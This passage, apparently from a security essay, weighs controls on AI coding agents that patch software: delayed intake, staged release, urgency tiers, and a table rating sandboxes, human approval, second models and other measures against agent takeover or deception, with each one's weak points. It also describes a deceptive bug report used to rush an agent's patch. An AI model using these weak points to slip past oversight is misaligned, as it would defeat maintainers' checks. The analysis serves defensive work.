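Fixed version references, which name one exact copy of a component, protected most of the Trivy users who had them. But this protection lasts only until the next update, and fixed references also block security fixes, so a project needs a routine for reviewing and accepting new versions.

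Robert recommends keeping new versions in an internal store until someone has checked them. Even a one-day delay would have kept out the altered versions of Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM from March 2026 and of Cline from February, because each was available for about half a day or less. That delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds updates, which went unnoticed for far longer. A delay also helps only if someone else tries the new version first and notices the problem.

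Chainguard, which builds its own copies of other people's software from source, reported that its customers escaped the Trivy attack. Chainguard has a commercial interest in this claim, but Homebrew's users escaped the same way. Rebuilding from source would not help against a bad patch from an agent, because the fault would be in the source.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its outage, works best against errors with visible effects. The first group of machines to receive a patch has to be large enough to reveal them. If a bad patch causes a visible failure on one machine in 1,000, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of revealing it, compared with over 99% for a group of 5,000. A patch that leaves a vulnerability open may cause no visible failure in a group of any size.

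A team should test rolling back to the previous version on machines that are already failing, since a correction may not reach them, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. Rolling back a security patch also restores the original flaw, which attackers may know about by then.

### Different delays for different patches

All these controls take time. SRLabs, a security company, argues that finding flaws improves security only if people can also quickly check the flaws, repair them, and release and install the fixes. The risk of delay can rise suddenly, as it did with a recent flaw in the programming language PHP. According to a timeline quoted by the blogger Willison, the security company Wiz found the flaw on 19 August 2026 and reported it privately five days later. By 21 October, working exploits were circulating online, so a few extra days of testing would have been much riskier in late October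 than in September.

Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on how fast attackers are moving. Suppose that 10,000 machines need a patch with a 2% chance of crashing all of them, and that an hour's trial on a small group would reveal the fault. Releasing the patch immediately would cause 200 crashes on average. If attackers are breaking into 10 machines an hour, waiting is worthwhile unless a break-in does more than 20 times as much harm as a crash. If they are breaking into 500 an hour, releasing the patch at once is better, even if a break-in is no worse than a crash.

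A project could set its rules in advance, so that nobody has to invent them during an attack. The times in this example are only illustrative:

| Situation | Checks before merging | Delay before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw | One maintainer, replay of the exploit and its variants; full review afterwards | An hour's trial on a small group, or none if attacks are spreading fast |
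| The flaw is public, with no known attacks | One maintainer, hidden tests and a second model | One day |
| The flaw is still private | Two people and all automated checks | Several days |
| The patch changes pipeline files or release tools | Two people, however urgent it is | At least a short trial |

A team can sometimes gain time by turning off the affected feature, as CodeRabbit did with RuboCop. This is usually easier to reverse than a rushed patch.

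Attackers could also exploit the faster process by filing a deceptive bug report that claims a flaw is already under attack, hoping that maintainers will rush the agent's patch through. Neither the agent nor the person who filed the report should be able to decide that a patch is urgent. Maintainers can look for separate evidence, such as CISA's list of exploited flaws, though the list may not include a new attack yet. Any relaxed rule should also expire automatically, because attackers can exploit it, as those who attacked LiteLLM did.

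The table below compares these designs with those that limit an agent's access. The ratings are judgements based on the incidents and experiments.

| Design | Takeover | Deception | Error | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission only to propose changes | Strong | Partial | Partial | Someone still has to judge the patch |
| Separate token for each task | Strong | Limits reach | Limits reach | The service that issues tokens becomes a target |
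| Rehearsed replacement of secrets | Partial | Little | None | Does not undo theft or changes to code |
| Sandbox without secrets | Partial | Strong against theft of secrets | Little | A harmful patch can still leave the sandbox |
| Keeping untrusted text away from tools | Little | Partial | None | The agent may lose information it needs |
| Human approval | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weakens as the number of patches grows |
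| Hidden tests, exploit replay and fuzzing | Little | Partial | Strong | Miss flaws that no test triggers |
| Comparison of behaviour | Little | Partial | Strong | Someone must decide which changes are intended |
| Second model | Little | Partial | Partial | May share the first model's errors |
| Signed records | Partial | None | Help with clean-up | A hijacked pipeline can sign malware |
| Fixed version references | Strong until the next update | Delay exposure | Delay exposure | Also keep out security fixes |
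| Delayed intake | Strong if others detect the attack quickly | Partial | Partial | Slow when a fix is urgent |
| Staged release | Partial | Little | Strong for visible faults | Hidden flaws pass every stage |
| Tested rollback | Partial | Partial | Strong for visible faults | Restores the old flaw and can't recover secrets |
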